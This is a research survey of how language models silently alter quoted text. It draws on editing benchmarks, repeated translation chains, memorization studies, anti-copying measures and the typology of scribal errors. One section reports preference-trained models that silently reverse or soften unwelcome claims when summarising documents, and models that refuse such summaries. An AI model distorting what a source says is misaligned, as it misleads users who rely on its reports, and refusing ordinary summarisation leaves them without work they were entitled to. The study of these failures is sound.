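| Model | After 2 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
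|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The claim that frontier models corrupt 25% of a document comes from the top three models, which averaged about 75 out of 100 at the end. Across all 19 models, the average loss was about half. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and scores had been rising quickly from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4.

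The averages make the damage look more gradual than it was. Models often completed a round trip almost perfectly and then lost ten points or more in the next one. These sudden failures accounted for about 80% of the total loss. By the end, half of Claude Opus 4.6's runs had had at least one such failure. Someone who checked the document after the first few edits could easily conclude that the model was safe to use.

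Weaker models mostly deleted content, while frontier models mostly kept it but introduced errors. An altered clause is harder to notice than a missing one, because the document still has the right number of clauses in the right places.

Longer documents degraded more. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from the input raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

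All four models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools did slightly worse than they did without them, even though a model that can search and replace does not have to write out the parts it leaves alone. GPT-5.4 still wrote out files itself about half the time. The researchers used a basic set of tools and chose tasks that a short program could not solve, so their results are weak evidence about simple jobs such as changing one date in a statute.

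The 25% figure is not a misquotation rate, because an expense in the wrong category lowers the score even if every word in the entry is correct, while a change of wording that the program treats as equivalent does not. Models also did relatively well on repetitive, highly structured documents such as records of chess games, whereas Wen and colleagues found the opposite with strings of symbols. Two findings do apply to quotation. A model can damage text it was supposed to preserve, and the risk grows with the length of the document and the number of edits. A quotation taken from an edited file should therefore be compared with the original source, not with the file.

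### Translating and retelling

In the children's game of telephone, each player whispers a message to the next, and the last version is often very different from the first. Several research groups have tested language models in a similar way, using each output as the next input.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, 100 times. One news story, which Llama 3.1 8B translated through Thai, reported a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs had wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After two round trips, the slabs had become one stone slab and the car was worth "up to" £50,000. In the version after ten round trips, a bus received a $50,000 fine, and in the version after a hundred, a small car received $50,000 in compensation.

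The damage depended heavily on the language. On news stories, Llama lost facts more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. More detailed restrictions in the prompt and a lower temperature both reduced the damage. At a temperature close to zero, the French chain lost a little accuracy in the first two round trips and then levelled off. This makes sense because a system that always gives the same output for the same input will stop changing a text once a round trip returns it unaltered, even if that text contains errors.

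Translation is a poor model of quotation in general because it replaces the original wording, but it does match one fairly common situation. If a model finds an English judge's words only in German translation, it has to translate them back into English. The result may express the same idea, but it will rarely be what the judge wrote, and presenting it in quotation marks would be silent drift.

Retelling is even further from copying. Mohamed and colleagues also asked models to rephrase 30 news stories repeatedly while keeping the full meaning. The wording quickly moved away from the original, as expected in a rephrasing task. The models also lost facts, which is more informative because they had been asked to keep them.

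Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, compared three tasks over chains of 50 steps. The models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. The researchers tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were, and related each property at the end of the chain to its value at the start:

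$y_{\text{end}}=I+s\,y_{\text{start}}$

If the slope $s$ is 0, all chains are expected to end at the same value, $I$, whatever the starting text. If $s$ is 1, differences between the starting texts survive in full. The looser tasks pulled texts more strongly towards a common end point. None of the four properties measures exact wording, so a verse with one wrong word could score almost the same as the original on all of them. The experiment supports a general expectation that drift grows as instructions become less strict, but it doesn't show how much a quotation would change.

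The wording of the prompt can also create the result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of experiments that use language models to simulate human societies, re-examined a telephone game from 2025 with a chain of 15 models. Each model had to pass on a message in its own words, but "as accurately as possible". With that phrase removed from the prompt, the meaning decayed significantly faster.

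They also told the models to be as inaccurate as possible, and found no statistically significant difference between that chain and the one with no instruction about accuracy. The p-value was 0.079, not far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so this doesn't show that the two were equally bad. The experiment measured similarity of meaning, so it doesn't show how many words changed.

*The PIMMUR Principles* treats the accuracy instruction as a flaw, because people who spread rumours don't receive one. For research on quotation, the instruction provides useful evidence that simply asking for accuracy can make a model stay closer to its source. The contrast between GPT-5.4's results in the clinical and interview tests also supports this. Anyone who reports an error rate for copying should therefore publish the prompt, and a user who wants exact words should ask for them explicitly.

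The clinical results allow a rough estimate for repeated plain copying, although none of these chains consisted of it. If each copy is correct with probability $p$ and later copies never repair an error, the share of quotations still correct after $k$ copies is $p^k$. At GPT-5.4's pass rate of 97.4%, about 77% would still be correct after ten copies, compared with about 99% at a pass rate of 99.9%. The 77% figure is probably too low, because copying a single quotation is easier than selecting one from several pages and naming its section.

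The assumption that errors are never repaired may also fail for famous texts. A model that has memorized a verse could correct a mistake in the copy it receives, just as GPT-4 wrote "red hand" where the later judgment had "read hand". It could also replace the user's edition with a more familiar one, and this too would make it harder to infer the chain of copies from the final wording. The clinical, interview and contract tests provide little evidence about this problem because their texts are mostly recent, synthetic or obscure. A better test would give a model the 1984 NIV text of Psalm 23 and count how often it changes "I shall not be in want" to "I lack nothing".

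## Why models change the wording

Silent drift probably has several causes. Researchers have measured some of them directly, though mostly on novels, encyclopedia articles and invented documents rather than scripture and law. The other proposed causes are still largely guesswork.

### Random slips

Small risks of error at each token add up over a long passage. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.999 will reproduce a 500-token passage intact only about 61% of the time. To do so 90% of the time, it needs a probability of about 0.9998 per token.

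Multiplying the token probabilities is correct, but treating them as equal is a simplification. Some words are almost impossible to get wrong, while at other points several words would fit. A passage with 499 certain tokens and one token at a probability of 0.61 can have the same chance of being quoted exactly as a passage with a small risk at every token. Its errors would all occur at that one token, though, rather than anywhere in the passage.

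Random slips also require random choice, so they cannot explain the misquotations in Kaiser's Bible test, which ran at temperature 0.

### Memory that is nearly exact

Errors at temperature 0 need a wrong token that is more likely than the right one. The experiments in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* gave models 50 tokens from a text in their training data and measured the probability of the next 50. They counted the exact continuation $s$ and also every continuation $v$ they could find within five token edits of it:

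$p_{\text{near}}=\sum_{v:\,d(v,s)\le 5}P(v\mid \text{first 50 tokens})$

No program can check every candidate. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, changing only two tokens in a 50-token passage gives more than a trillion versions. The method therefore follows only the 20 most likely partial continuations at each step, which makes its totals lower bounds.

The *Great Gatsby* passage with the missing full stop is one of many like it. For 1,606 sequences from the novel, Llama 2 70B gave the exact text a probability below 0.001, but gave the near versions a combined probability of at least 0.001. In one of these sequences, nearly exact text had a probability of 0.777 and differed from the original in the spacing after the dash in "money—that".

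For 1,289 of the 1,606 sequences, the exact text had a probability of zero. The experiments sampled each token from only the model's 40 most likely tokens, so a probability of zero means that at least one correct token was outside the top 40. Under those settings, repeating the request would never produce the exact text.

Always taking the most likely token (temperature 0) can also make a quotation worse. For another sequence from the novel, Llama 1 13B at temperature 0 gives a slightly wrong continuation, which has a probability of 0.1477. The exact text has a probability of 0.1431, so random sampling would produce it about one time in seven, but temperature 0 never would.

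Larger models memorize more text, but not always more exactly. The number of *Gatsby* sequences that Llama 2 models could reproduce exactly or almost exactly rose from 240 for the smallest model to 4,324 for the largest. The exact text had 28% of the total probability in the typical sequence from the smallest model, but 13% in the typical sequence that only the largest could reproduce. Larger models did reproduce exactly many passages that smaller ones had memorized inexactly. A larger model may therefore correct some misquotations but introduce others in passages that a smaller model could not have reproduced at all.

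These figures do not measure how much silent drift results. The edits included spelling, punctuation and small changes of syntax, and a checker who ignores spacing would miss the edit after "money". The models also started with 50 tokens of the passage, whereas a chatbot may have only a reference such as "Obadiah 1:16".

Models also remember some texts far better than others. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and measured the probability of the exact text at each point. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced an almost perfect copy of the book.

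Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons for this are not fully understood. Whatever the reasons, a good result on one text is weak evidence about another, which fits the gap between John 3:16 and Obadiah in Kaiser's results.

### Several versions of one text

A model's training data can contain many translations of a verse, several amended forms of a statute, and many misquotations of both. For example, people often quote 1 Timothy 6:10 as "money is the root of all evil", although the King James Version has "the love of money". If the short form is more common online, a model may well learn it better than the verse.

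A simple model of prediction shows how versions could compete. Let $h$ be the request and everything written so far. An ideal predictor would weigh each version $v$ by how likely it is to be the one in use:

$P(x\mid h)=\sum_v P(v\mid h)\,P_v(x\mid h)$

Here $P_v(x\mid h)$ is the probability of the next word $x$ in version $v$. If the user asks for the NIV, its weight should be close to 1. If the user names no version, the weights depend on how often each one appears. Suppose 40% of copies follow one version, and the other 60% are split equally between two versions that share a word at the first place where the three versions differ. At temperature 0, the predictor writes the shared word and then follows one of the two less common versions.

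This ideal predictor might give the wrong version, but it would never blend two. After writing "his one and only", it would rule out the King James Version and so could not add "begotten". Llama's blended John 3:16 therefore suggests that the model either does not keep the versions separate or learned the blend from someone else's misquotation.

Both possibilities are conjecture. Mubarak and colleagues attribute the poor hadith scores to the same saying circulating in different words, which is plausible but untested. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* suggests that the small changes in *The Great Gatsby* come from either multiple editions in the training data or ordinary variation in English syntax, and leaves the question to future work. A proper test would compare how often each version appears in a model's training data with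 how often the model produces it.

### Unwelcome content

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text. Developers then train it on example answers and, usually, on pairs of answers with the better one marked. This last step, preference training, can make a model less faithful to a document it is given.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents to measure the effect. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study, and they differ only in the claim. One makes a claim that models normally accept, and the other makes a conflicting one, such as health misinformation, a social stereotype or a false sum.

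Each model summarised every document in one sentence, and a separate model judged whether the summary reported the claim as written. A faithful summary with a clearly separate disclaimer also passed. All 22 model versions did worse on the unwelcome claims, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. For four open models, the researchers could measure this gap at successive stages of training:

| Model | After example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
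|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

In every case the gap grew most during preference training, and the failures also became harder to see. When Tulu 3 70B summarised unwelcome claims on safety-related topics, the share of summaries that silently stated the opposite rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

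Further experiments support the idea that the training causes the gap. Zahraei and colleagues repeated the preference training of a Tulu model with pairs that favoured faithful summaries, and the gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7. When they instead removed safety-related examples from the training data, the gap on safety topics fell from 40.4 points to 32.9, so those examples explain only part of that gap. They could not separate the effect of the training method from that of the preferences it used.

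These were summaries rather than quotations, so the models had to choose their own words, which gave them room to soften or reverse a claim. In a version of the test closer to quotation, models were asked for the study's conclusion "exactly as it is stated in the document". The gap for Llama 3.1 70B was only 2.5 points, compared with 26.1 for summaries, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 45.4, the largest in the study.

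Even this version did not measure exact wording, because the judge checked only whether the output kept the claim. It also counted refusals as failures. In the summary test, Claude refused 46.6% of the unwelcome documents on safety topics and silently reversed only 1.3%, so refusals, which a reader would notice, may account for much of its 45.4-point gap.

The formal templates probably also made silent reversals more common. When Zahraei and colleagues used 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, they found only two silent reversals in 4,592 responses. The models mostly weakened the claims instead, for example by writing that a post "claims" something.

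If the same training affects quotations, models should alter a harsh verse or a discriminatory old statute more often than a neutral passage of similar length and fame. Zahraei and colleagues did not test this.

### Measures against copying

Companies have a legal reason to stop their models from reciting copyrighted books, and some ways of doing this can turn an exact quotation into a paraphrase.

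The clearest evidence comes from a research filter described in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022). Whenever a new token would complete a sequence found in the training data, the filter made the model choose another. This prevented long exact quotations, but the models still produced close copies with misspellings, altered punctuation or spacing, and substitutions such as "&" for "and". To save space, the filter covered only sequences that occurred more than once in the training data, so it would affect widely copied texts such as scripture the most.

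The recitation filter in Google's Gemini API stops the output instead of changing it. Halas ran into it while translating text from their own website (*FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*). Martin_Phee had the same problem with public documents from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (*RECITATION just started out the blue*). A later post, *finishReason*, describes a legal assistant whose answers broke off while it was analysing users' own contracts and leases. These are individual forum complaints, so they don't show how often the filter stops output.

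A stopped answer is not silent drift, but the advice in the replies could cause it. Both Halas and Martin_Phee were told to raise the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. If the right token has probability $p$ at temperature 1 and a single rival has the rest, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$p_T=\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}$

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers a token's probability from 0.999 to 0.969. At that probability per token, the model would reproduce a 50-token quotation exactly 21% of the time instead of 95%. A developer who followed this advice might avoid the filter only because the quotations were no longer exact.

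Training can have a similar effect. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, collected passages that a model had memorised, had another model paraphrase them, and used preference training to favour the paraphrases. They then tested whether the model continued passages from books and whether it could quote public-domain books and poems on request. In both tests, an answer counted as a success if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.5:

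| Model | Continued book passages | Quoted on request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 16.0% | 26.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B, built from it | 1.2% | 28.0% |
| Tulu 3, instructed not to copy | 1.0% | 17.3% |
| Tulu 3, trained to prefer paraphrases | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| Tulu 3, trained with a switch, copying allowed | 0.4% | 27.5% |

Training Tulu 3 to prefer paraphrases removed most of its ability to quote, even though the requests were legitimate and the works were out of copyright. The same training of the base model directly cut requested quotation from 26.5% to 1.5%. When Chen and colleagues instead trained the model to copy or paraphrase as instructed, it could still quote when copying was allowed, so it had kept the text in memory.

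The scores don't show whether the failed answers were paraphrases, inventions or refusals. The training method was also a research method, so the results don't show that any company trains its chatbot this way. Ordinary training after pre-training did not reduce Tulu 3's ability to quote on request, but it made the model much less likely to continue a book passage. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, likewise found that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B recites books far more than the finished version.

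Another approach prevents a model from memorising the exact text. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, left some tokens out of the calculation that corrects a model during training. The model still reads those tokens but never learns to predict them, so it has to guess when it reaches the same place in a quotation. When one token in four was left out, the models first departed from a memorised text at one of those tokens in 81.4% of cases.

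One wrong guess can cause a model to get the rest of a passage wrong. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested 500-token continuations after training that skipped only 2% of tokens. After 128 exposures to each text, a normally trained model scored above 0.95 on ROUGE-L for most of them, while models trained with skipping stayed below 0.4. A model that missed only the skipped tokens would have scored about 0.98. Skipping tokens in training therefore seems more likely to produce invented text than a quotation with one word changed.

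At least one publicly released family of models uses this method. *Apertus* (2025) reports that its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models showed no more than baseline recall of books deliberately added to their training data, however often the books were repeated. Anyone who wants exact quotations from such a model should supply the text.

### Telling the causes apart

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors:

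| Cause | Same request many times | At temperature 0 | Another sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Errors in different places | Errors disappear | More errors in longer passages |
| Nearly exact memory | Often the same error | Error can remain | More errors in rarely copied texts |
| Competing versions | A few readings, found in other copies | One reading wins | More errors where versions differ |
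| Unwelcome content | Changes to the same claim | Changes can remain | Fewer changes when the claim is acceptable |
| Measures against copying | Paraphrases or stopped answers | Problem can remain | Base model recites the text correctly |

Repeated sampling is the easiest way to tell random slips from memorised mistakes. If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong at random, two recitations of a 500-token passage will rarely contain the same mistake, and a word-by-word majority vote over many recitations should recover the text. A vote would not help if the model had memorised the mistake.

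Famous passages often exist in more versions than rare ones, so comparing the two may not show whether fame or the number of versions affects a model's wording. John 3:16 and the First Amendment are both famous, but John 3:16 has many translations and the First Amendment has essentially one official wording. A test should therefore vary fame and the number of versions separately, and keep passage length the same.

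To test whether unwelcome content leads models to change the wording, a researcher could put a provision in the model's input, ask for an exact copy, and vary only what the provision allows or forbids. Memory matters much less when the text is supplied. The researcher would need to compare every word, since Zahraei and colleagues' judge could pass a copy with several changes.

Researchers comparing base and finished models should test both continuing a passage and quoting on request, because training affected the two very differently in Tulu 3. They can make this comparison only when a developer releases both versions.

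The effect of copyright precautions is harder to isolate. Anyone may copy German statutes, so a filter limited to protected works would not explain why most models recited them badly. Broader training against copying could explain it, because when Chen and colleagues trained a model this way on ordinary web pages, it became worse at quoting old books and poems. A developer can at least test the effect of an instruction by running the same model with and without it, as Chen and colleagues did with Tulu 3.

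## Sorting the changes by type of scribal error

Researchers need to describe misquotations consistently before they can compare their causes. Textual critics have names for most kinds of copying error, and many suit a model's misquotations. Others imply a cause, such as a wandering eye or a misheard word, that does not fit a program working from text.

### The traditional types

The simplest classification has four classes: addition, omission, transposition (a change of order) and substitution. The Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian already used them, as the University of Helsinki's *Error, types of* points out. Critics divide these classes into finer types:

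| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Skipping between similar endings | Most manuscripts of 1 John 2:23 lack its second half. In Greek, both halves end with the same three words. |
| Writing something twice | One copy of Romans 8:1 has "now no condemnation now condemnation". |
| Transposition | Copies of Paul's letters often differ between "Jesus Christ" and "Christ Jesus". |
| Substituting a synonym | In Acts 20:28, some copies have "church of God" and others "church of the Lord". |
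| Replacing a hard reading with an easier one | A manuscript of the Roman novelist Petronius has "Sathana" (Satan) for "Athana" (Athena). |
| Harmonising with a parallel passage | Luke's Lord's Prayer begins "Father", but many copies have Matthew's longer opening, "Our Father in heaven". |
| Blending two versions | At Luke 24:53, some copies have "blessing God", some "praising God", and many "praising and blessing God". |
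| Modernising | A doctor copying an old medical treatise replaces its technical terms. |
| Absorbing a marginal note | The angel who stirs the pool in John 5:4 is missing from the earliest copies and probably began as a note. |

The examples from 1 John and Romans come from *Disturbing Dittographies* (Wallace, Clear and McGuire, 2024), a study of repeated text in New Testament manuscripts. The Petronius and medical examples are from the University of Helsinki's *Copying of texts*, which attributes "Sathana" to the influence of Christian thought. The others are standard cases.

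### Which types fit a language model

Doubling and transposition describe visible features of the text, so the terms apply easily to model output. Llama 3.1 8B's version of Romans 6, from Kaiser's Bible test, contains both.

Skipping is harder to apply to models because the term implies a cause. A scribe looking back and forth between the source and the copy could return to the wrong one of two similar phrases. A model doesn't read by eye, but it may make a similar mistake when copying from its input, if Wen and colleagues are right that it finds its place by matching what it has just written. This explanation doesn't cover recitation from memory, where the model has no source text to return to.

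A neutral description would be "omission between repeated words", and a program can find such omissions. If words $r_a$ to $r_b$ of the reference text are missing, the test is whether

$r_{a-1}=r_b$

The last missing word must be the same as the last word before the gap. Some omissions will pass this test by chance, especially those ending in common words such as "the", so a researcher should check how often randomly chosen stretches of the same length also pass.

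Misread letters and misheard words are even less suitable categories. *Philo-L1* (Ferrara, 2026) gives an example from a manuscript of Virgil, in which *creber* ("frequent") became *greber* because *c* and *g* looked alike in an old script. A model reciting from memory works with tokens, not letter shapes, so it cannot confuse letters because they look alike. It could still repeat an error from a badly scanned book in its training data. Models that read page images or transcribe speech could make such errors themselves.

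The synonym category describes the models' changes well, but the traditional explanation for synonyms may not apply. According to the University of Helsinki, a copyist who keeps a whole phrase and its meaning in mind may write a different word with the same sense, and copyists who understood the text well were more likely to do this. Two models wrote "holy mountain" for the NIV's "holy hill" in Obadiah, which looks like the same kind of change. But the King James Version uses "mountain", so the models may have mixed two translations instead.

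The same problem affects harmonising and blending. Llama's "begotten" in John 3:16 could be a blend of the NIV with the King James version of the verse, or a harmonisation with 1 John 4:9, where the King James also has "only begotten Son". The word matches both passages, so the wording alone cannot show which one influenced the model, if either did.

Classifying a change as an "easier reading" requires a measure of how easy a word is. Word frequencies, or probabilities from an unrelated language model, would be fairer than probabilities from the model that made the error, which would make the test circular. At temperature 0, a model always outputs its most probable token, so every mistake would count as an easier reading.

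Models can do the reverse of modernising and insert older wording, as with "begotten" in a modern translation and possibly "mountain". It is therefore better to record which period or edition the new wording matches than to assume that changes always move towards current usage.

Models could plausibly absorb notes into quotations because many web pages print footnotes, headings and commentary next to the text. None of the published misquotations is clearly an example. DeepSeek-R1 added fines to Article 45 of China's Advertising Law, possibly because it learned the article from a commentary that printed the duty and the penalty together. Harmonisation with Article 64, which imposes the fines, would explain the addition equally well.

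Some model errors have no good equivalent in the traditional list. Xu and colleagues' error classes for Chinese statutes include refusals and wrong paragraph numbers. These matter when a model is asked to "quote Article 25(2)", but they rarely arise when a scribe copies a book from beginning to end.

### No scribal study of model output

No published study appears to have sorted language models' misquotations by the traditional types of scribal error. The closest studies use either language models or scribal categories, but for other purposes.

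Aguilar-Canto, Espinosa-Juárez and Calvo (2025), in *Simulating Complex Immediate Textual Variation with Large Language Models*, used six models to simulate copyists of invented news stories. They told the models to paraphrase the stories, created omissions with a script that deleted a random sentence, and then measured how close each copy's embedding was to the original's. The results show how far requested paraphrases move from a text, but not what models do when asked to copy it exactly.

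*From Outliers to Errors* (2026) sorts model errors by type in translations of Pali Buddhist texts. In the group of translations that had drifted furthest, the most common major error was omission or truncation, with 52 cases, followed by errors in doctrinal terms and confusion about who does what. Claude Sonnet 4.6's largest class of major errors was doctrinal terms, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was confused roles. These categories would also suit a study of quotations, although quoting, unlike translating, should involve no choice of words.

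Ferrara uses the scribal types to create errors instead of sorting them. Scripts put nine classes of artificial error into Latin sentences, and a small model learned to repair them from about 4.8 million pairs of damaged and correct sentences. The model restored 74% of test sentences exactly. Accuracy was lowest, at 70%, for skips between similar words, where the model has to supply missing text of unknown length. The same scripts could produce test cases for a quotation checker, but they would not measure how often language models make each error, because Ferrara chose the number of examples in each class.

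### Profiling a scribe by unique readings

Textual critics also want to know which kinds of change a particular scribe tended to make. This is hard to tell when the manuscript the scribe copied from is lost, because any odd wording might already have been in it.

In the 1960s, Ernest Colwell, an American New Testament scholar, proposed identifying a scribe's own changes by looking only at singular readings, which are variants found in no other known copy. If a scribe had inherited a variant, other copies would probably have it too, so a singular reading is more likely to be the scribe's own work.

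Head (2004), in *The Habits of New Testament Copyists*, summarises Colwell's profiles of the scribes of three early papyri. The scribe of P66 was sloppy, copied syllable by syllable and often wrote nonsense. The scribe of P45 copied phrases and clauses, and cared more about conveying the sense briefly than about the exact words. The scribe of P75 copied letter by letter and intended to be accurate.

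Royse's *Scribal Habits in Early Greek New Testament Papyri* (2010) extended the method to six papyri and also studied their corrections. Head reports, for example, that the scribe of P72 spelled irregularly, tended to drop one word at a time, and made changes that suggested a theological interest in the deity of Christ.

In all six papyri, the scribes omitted text more often than they added it. Royse counted 337 omissions and 130 additions. This challenged an old rule of textual criticism, "prefer the shorter reading", which assumes that scribes usually added words.

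Wilson (2011), in *Scribal Habits in Greek New Testament Manuscripts*, found the same tendency in a much larger sample. Among singular readings from 33 chapters of the New Testament, there were 1,712 omissions and 1,088 additions. Wilson also counted how many omissions occurred between words with similar beginnings or endings:

| Words omitted | Omissions | With similar beginnings or endings |
|---|---|---|
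| 1 | 1,143 | 27% |
| 2 | 246 | 41% |
| 3–7 | 230 | 60% |
| 8 or more | 93 | 74% |

We would expect this pattern if many long omissions came from skipping and short ones had other causes. Doubling accounted for only 98 of the 1,088 additions.

Barbara Aland, one of several critics of the method, objected that it considers only singular readings, which are a small part of a papyrus. She instead compared papyri with a modern critical edition. Wilson replies that the editors of that edition preferred shorter readings, so comparing papyri with it is not a fair test of whether scribes shortened the text.

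Dirk Jongkind argued that Royse's results hardly contradict the old rule. The eighteenth-century critic Griesbach, who wrote its classic version, already made exceptions for short omissions and for skips between similar endings, and most of the omissions Royse found were of these kinds. Wilson answers that one- and two-word omissions make up 81% of all omissions, too many to treat as an exception. This is a good argument against using the rule in practice, even if Jongkind describes Griesbach's position correctly.

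Proving that a reading is singular is also hard. Head admits wrongly including some readings in an earlier study, and in 2004 checked each reading against four reference works. Even a reading that passes this check could come from a lost manuscript. Wilson (2026), in a book also called *Scribal Habits in Greek New Testament Manuscripts*, returns to these questions of method with more than ten thousand readings.

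### Unique readings in models

Colwell's method is unnecessary when a model copies from its input, because the tester has the exact source and knows that the model introduced every difference. The method could help when a model recites from memory, since the training data is usually unknown, but it has a serious weakness in that case.

Colwell's method deliberately sets aside errors that more than one model makes, as the six inexact versions of Obadiah 1:16 from Kaiser's test illustrate. All six models wrote "have drunk", and every other variant in the collation appeared in at least two versions. If each change counts separately, the collation has no singular readings, and the six faulty quotations would add nothing to their models' profiles. Models trained on many of the same web pages may often share errors in this way.

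A variant that only one model produces isn't necessarily that model's invention, so a researcher would have to search every translation for it, and perhaps common misquotations too. A researcher can also give a model the same passage again, or a thousand new ones, which isn't possible with dead scribes. The simplest profile would count every departure from the reference text and report separately how many match another edition and how many are unique.

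Omissions and additions would be a good place to start, since any alignment program can count them. The share of omissions probably varies between models, as it did in Laban and colleagues' editing tests.

Scribal and model errors can also be compared by how often they leave visible damage. Wilson classified 750 variants that had very little support in other manuscripts. Only four (0.5%) made the text easier to understand, while 55 (7%) produced nonsense and 64 (9%) made the text harder to understand. Wilson concludes that scribes mainly damaged the text and that later correctors made it smoother. Most of the models' misquotations described so far make good sense, and some read better than the original. But people probably chose to publish these examples partly because they were deceptive, and no one has made a comparable count for models.

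### Coding the change, its effect and its cause

Even specialists use the traditional names inconsistently. Textbooks usually define a dittography, or doubling, as an accidental repetition. Wallace and colleagues define it simply as a repetition of what was initially written, in the same or similar words, and leave its cause to case-by-case judgment. They cite Colwell's warning against classifying readings first by intention, and David Parker's stricter rule that "only the production of complete nonsense can safely be called accidental."

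In 1 John 2:23, for example, many critics hold that scribes skipped the second half of the verse, but some hold that scribes added it by repetition. Wallace and colleagues point out that an accidental repetition could not have produced the new words "everyone who confesses". Both sides agree about which manuscripts include the second half, so they could record the same visible difference and disagree only about its cause.

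Deciding on a cause too early can also lead people to blame the wrong text. In the DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, the Gemini model's conversion of a PDF differed from the reference text in 3.34% of words. Most of the differences came from faults in the reference, such as "COvID-19" for "COVID-19" and many words still hyphenated from line breaks.

A scheme for quotations could therefore record three things separately:

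1. **The visible change.** Coders give both wordings, name the operation, and note any match with another edition or a nearby passage. Anyone with the texts should be able to verify this part.
2. **The effect on meaning.** Someone who knows the subject rates it as none, slight or substantial, and gives a reason.
3. **The suspected cause.** Coders write "unknown" unless they have evidence, and say what the evidence is.

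Llama 3.1 8B's recitation of Romans 6 in the King James Version makes a good test. It differs from the reference text in three places:

| King James Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Visible change | Effect on meaning | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| through Jesus Christ our Lord | in Christ Jesus our Lord | One word substituted and two transposed; matches the New King James Version | Slight: "through" and "in" describe the relation to Christ differently | Another translation, or Romans 8:39 |
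| obey it in the lusts thereof | obey the same | Phrase replaced by a shorter one | Substantial: the lusts are gone | Unknown |
| (nothing) | What then? | Two words added; they repeat a question in the chapter | None | Unknown |

The match with the New King James Version is only weak evidence for the first suspected cause, because the King James itself has "in Christ Jesus our Lord" at Romans 8:39. The traditional labels would have hidden this uncertainty. Labelling a change "harmonisation" would have meant assuming that it came from a parallel passage, and labelling the second "What then?" as "dittography", in its usual sense, would have meant assuming that it was a slip.

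The second change also appears in some early Greek manuscripts, which lack the words about lusts and have only "obey it". Llama was supposed to be quoting an English translation that includes those words, so the agreement is very probably a coincidence. This is a reason to record that the output matches another text without naming that text as the source.

Two people should code a sample independently to see whether the categories are clear. Their raw rate of agreement can be misleading if one category is very common, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

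$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If both coders rate 90% of changes as harmless and 10% as substantial, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44, and the coders may disagree about many of the substantial changes.

### Typed events in Qur'an recitation

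In *What Counts as a Mistake?* (September 2026), Al Mdfaa, Askarbekuly and colleagues show how much work such categories need in practice. They annotated 100 recordings of people reciting the Qur'an from memory. Speech recognition software had transcribed the recordings, and a reviewer compared each transcript with the reference text.

The reviewer marked each difference as an "event" and gave it one of ten labels. Three labels are for uncorrected substitutions, omissions and insertions. Two are for mistakes that the reciter corrected. The other five are for harmless differences, such as a repeated phrase, an accepted spelling, or an opening formula recited before the verse.

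Of 314 verse units, 233 (74%) had no event. The recordings, including the opening formulas, had 162 events, of which 73 (45%) were harmless or corrected. A program that reported every difference as a mistake would have been wrong almost half the time.

Al Mdfaa and colleagues selected the recordings deliberately, and 46 of the 100 came from one person, so these figures are not error rates for reciters in general. They also do not measure how often language models misquote the Qur'an. By design, each label describes how the transcript differs from the reference text, not whether the reciter or the software caused the difference.

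Type and effect need separate fields when classifying changes to a quotation, because the same type of change can have very different effects. Omitting "no" from the First Amendment reverses the law, while omitting "an" leaves bad grammar. The study by Al Mdfaa and colleagues seems to count against a three-part scheme, since they merged their earlier separate fields for the type of event and for whether it was a mistake. They did so because the verdict always depended on the type, which makes sense for recitation, where the rules treat a simple repetition as harmless.

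Finding differences was much easier than classifying them. A plain comparison program scored 0.826 out of 1 for locating events, but only 0.525 when the label also had to be right. Al Mdfaa and colleagues then gave coding agents 20 minutes to write a better program from the annotation guide and 20 worked examples. Seven of the eight programs scored between 0.795 and 0.892 with labels included. The eighth, written by the open model gpt-oss-120B, failed to normalise Arabic spelling and scored 0.143.

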